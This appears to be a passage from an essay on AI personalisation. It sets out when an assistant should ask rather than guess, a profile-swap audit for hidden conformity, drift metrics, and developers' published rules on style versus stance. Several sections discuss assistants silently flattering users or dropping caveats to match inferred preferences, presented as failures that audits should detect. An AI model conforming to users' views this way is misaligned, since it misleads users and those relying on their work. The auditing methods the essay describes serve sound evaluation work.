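Sometimes a question is the cheapest way to settle what an edit meant. Suppose the system thinks one reading has probability $p$ and the other $1-p$. Acting on the wrong reading costs $L$ seconds in each of the next $n$ drafts, and a question costs $c$ seconds. Asking saves time if

$$(1-p)\,n\,L > c$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system is 70% sure the analyst's deletions mean "prefers short notes" and not "dislikes caveats". If it guesses wrong, she loses two minutes on each of ten notes, so the expected loss is six minutes. A question takes 15 seconds, so the system should ask. If she changes "Best regards" to "Thanks", a wrong guess would make her lose about two seconds per note, or six seconds in expectation with the same odds and ten notes. A question would take longer than that, so it would only be a nuisance.

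The formula leaves out harm to the reader. If the analyst's director makes a bad decision because a caveat is missing, the harm is far greater than two minutes of editing, so the system should ask about caveats more readily than it would if only the analyst's time mattered.

*PersonaMail* already asks users why they made an edit, but its test did not isolate how much time those questions cost or saved.

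OpenAI applies similar reasoning to actions. According to KIberblick, the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

### How to audit a system by swapping profiles

Developers can test for hidden conformity by asking a model the same questions while changing only the user profile, then comparing the answers.

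1. The auditor asks each question with no profile, with a user's profile and with a profile that has the opposite preferences.
2. The auditor asks each question again with the user's profile, to see how often an answer changes by chance.
3. A reviewer who cannot see the profiles compares the facts, options, qualifications and stance in each pair of answers, and ignores the style.

The reviewer finds that 30 answers change in substance between the two profiles, and that 8 change when the auditor merely repeats the question. The share that shifts beyond chance is

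$$\frac{30-8}{200} = 11\%$$

This figure is rough because it comes from only 200 questions. If the two counts are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 17%. An auditor would need several thousand questions to tell whether a new version had cut the rate from 11% to 8%.

The answers without a profile catch what the swap misses, such as a warning that the model drops for both profiles.

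A change can be legitimate. Suppose 12 of the 30 changes follow from a fact about the user, such as a nut allergy, and in another 4 the response includes an explanation of what changed and why. The remaining 14 may be hidden conformity, but some will be chance variation, so the auditor should ask those questions several more times with each profile before drawing a conclusion about any one change. The auditor should also check the 4 disclosed changes for accuracy.

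The choice of questions and profiles also affects the result. Political questions will produce a higher rate than questions about recipes, so an overall rate is hard to interpret without a breakdown by subject. Opposite profiles differ more than real users do, but they make a fault easier to find. Changing one attribute at a time takes more runs but shows which attribute caused the change. A person should review at least a sample of the answers, because models are unreliable judges of personalised text.

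### What to track over time

A single audit cannot detect drift. For that, a developer has to repeat the same measurements with the same requests, for example every month.

| Measure | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Between-user variety | Send one request with many users' profiles and compare the answers across users | Different users' answers become more alike |
| Within-user variety | Send an open request many times with one user's profile and count the distinct ideas | The same few ideas keep returning |
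| Accuracy by profile | Ask questions with known answers, using each type of profile | Accuracy falls for one group |

Developers need both measures of variety because personalisation can raise one while lowering the other. They also need to examine users' finished texts, since people may rewrite a uniform set of drafts or accept only part of a varied set. A comparison group using a generic assistant would help separate the effect of personalisation from changes in the underlying model or in what people write about.

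Average accuracy can hide serious harm to a small group of users. Suppose a system answers correctly 90% of the time for 950 users and 60% of the time for another 50. Its average is 88.5%, only 1.5 points lower than if it were 90% accurate for everyone. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the model harmed 2% of users, and standard tests did not detect the harm.

These measurements also raise a privacy problem, because realistic tests need realistic profiles. Auditors could ask volunteers for their profiles, though volunteers may differ from other users. They could also invent profiles, which would make the test less realistic.

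### What developers' rules say

OpenAI already distinguishes style from stance in its published rules. Some of its defaults, which it calls guidelines, can change with the context. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing (OpenAI, 2025). Only an explicit instruction can change the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and requiring an explicit instruction keeps any change visible.

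The October revision removes most of the detailed style rules so that style can follow people's preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer this wish from a guess about what they want to hear. Explicit instructions must also override preferences that the model infers from context, if the instructions come from the same source or a higher one.

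OpenAI's new Model Spec, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against optimising for immediate approval and also against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but the decision is hers. With the analyst, the model would point out that a note without caveats could mislead her director, then write it that way if she insisted.

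The rules on disclosure are less complete. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately. However, Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as telling the model to use personal information "silently or naturally" when possible. That is sensible when the model suggests recipes to a vegan, but it offers less protection when the model leaves out something the user doesn't know about, because she has no reason to ask.

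The Spec also covers writing for other people, where information that suits a private answer may be inappropriate. For example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, an email it drafts to her colleagues should not reveal it.

These rules have limits even as written. OpenAI has committed to never letting personalisation override anything above the level of a guideline, and Mowshowitz reports that the October revision did not change this commitment. But the commitment covers only ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products. OpenAI encourages companies that build products on its models to follow it but does not require them to. The Spec also describes how the model should behave, while memory and custom instructions are features of the product around it. A model could follow every rule and still mislead the analyst because the memory system had stored her mistake without the correction.

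Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of the Spec and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores cover every kind of behaviour in the Spec, so a model could do well overall and still conform to users' views. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the new version either.

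The Model Spec is mainly for people to read and debate, whereas Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written mainly for the model itself. It describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and is the final authority for the company's other guidance. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document plays a crucial part in training and deliberately explains the reasons behind Anthropic's intentions. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He also objects to OpenAI treating "love humanity" as style guidance that it could retire.

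The advantage of a rule for personalisation is that outsiders can test it. If only an explicit instruction may change the model's stance, an auditor can swap user profiles, give no such instruction and count how often the stance changes. Good character might deal better with cases that no rule covers, such as a grieving user who wants reassurance about a medical decision, but it is harder to say in advance which answers would count as failures. OpenAI is also asking for more judgement than before, and says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't address. A model that gets better at this will also get better at inferring which answer a user hopes for.

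Anthropic, like OpenAI, acknowledges that its models may fall short of its aims, and promises to report where they do in the documents it publishes about each model. Its constitution covers its main general-access models, but some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

### Limits at three levels

Companies' rules are only one possible source of limits. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposed three levels of limits, and Kirk and colleagues developed the idea a year later. A lower level can add restrictions or choices but cannot permit what a higher one forbids.

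| Level | Who sets the limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National or international authorities | Nobody may personalise a model to incite genocide |
| Organisation | The company or community that provides the model | One provider allows far-left and far-right positions, while another allows only centrist ones |
| User | The individual | A user chooses the reading level, the style and what the system remembers |

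This approach follows the principle of proportionality, under which restrictions should be strongest where the potential harm is greatest. Users get the most freedom over choices that pose little risk to others.

This arrangement deals well with harmful content but less well with hidden conformity. The analyst's note, which omits the cost of switching, is legal, breaks no content policy and matches her apparent preference, so it passes at all three levels. The problem is that the system guessed her preference and never told her. To catch this, a limit has to cover how the system adapts, as OpenAI's requirement for an explicit instruction does. Kirk and colleagues recognise part of the problem, since they do not assume that people would, on reflection, endorse what a system learned from their behaviour.

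Homogenisation is also hard to attribute to any one choice, because it can result from many choices that are each sensible, as in the game that Thejaswi and colleagues describe. Giving each user more control would not solve this.

### Who should set the limits?

The case for letting users decide how an assistant behaves rests on autonomy. People disagree about values, and a person who wants a blunt or partisan assistant may resent a company's idea of balance. Leaving the defaults alone is not neutral, because somebody's preferences shaped them. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one early project, five contractors supplied half of the feedback data, and in another, about 20 workers supplied 80%.

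But users can only control what they can see, and many would choose flattery. Choosing an agreeable assistant also affects other people, for example when the user doesn't apologise to someone they have wronged. Kirk and colleagues suggest that John Stuart Mill's principle of liberty would permit personalisation that harms nobody else, while the ideas of Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might require it to serve the common good. The second view gives more reason to protect variety in public writing, but it also gives someone the power to define the common good.

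Companies can act quickly and hold the data that an audit needs. OpenAI presents its role as limited. It argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey, based on its own view of what is good for society, would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. It therefore sets some firm boundaries and lets users and developers change most defaults. Yet OpenAI writes both the boundaries and the defaults, and its own staff approve changes to them. It does accept outside criticism, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it asked the public where they disagree with the latest version of the rulebook.

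OpenAI also gives developers a lot of freedom because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose customers. Competition may well discourage excessive restrictions, but it does little to prevent flattery, because Cheng and colleagues found that flattery can make people more inclined to return.

Governments can bind every company to rules and enforce them, which voluntary documents cannot do, but governments are slow. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues pointed to the United Kingdom's bill to regulate social media, which had not passed more than a decade after such platforms appeared. A government that decided which political positions an assistant could adapt to would also have a troubling influence over what people read and write.

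That objection is much weaker against disclosure rules. A law could require companies to show users what they have inferred about them, or to publish the results of profile-swap audits, without deciding which opinions an assistant may express.
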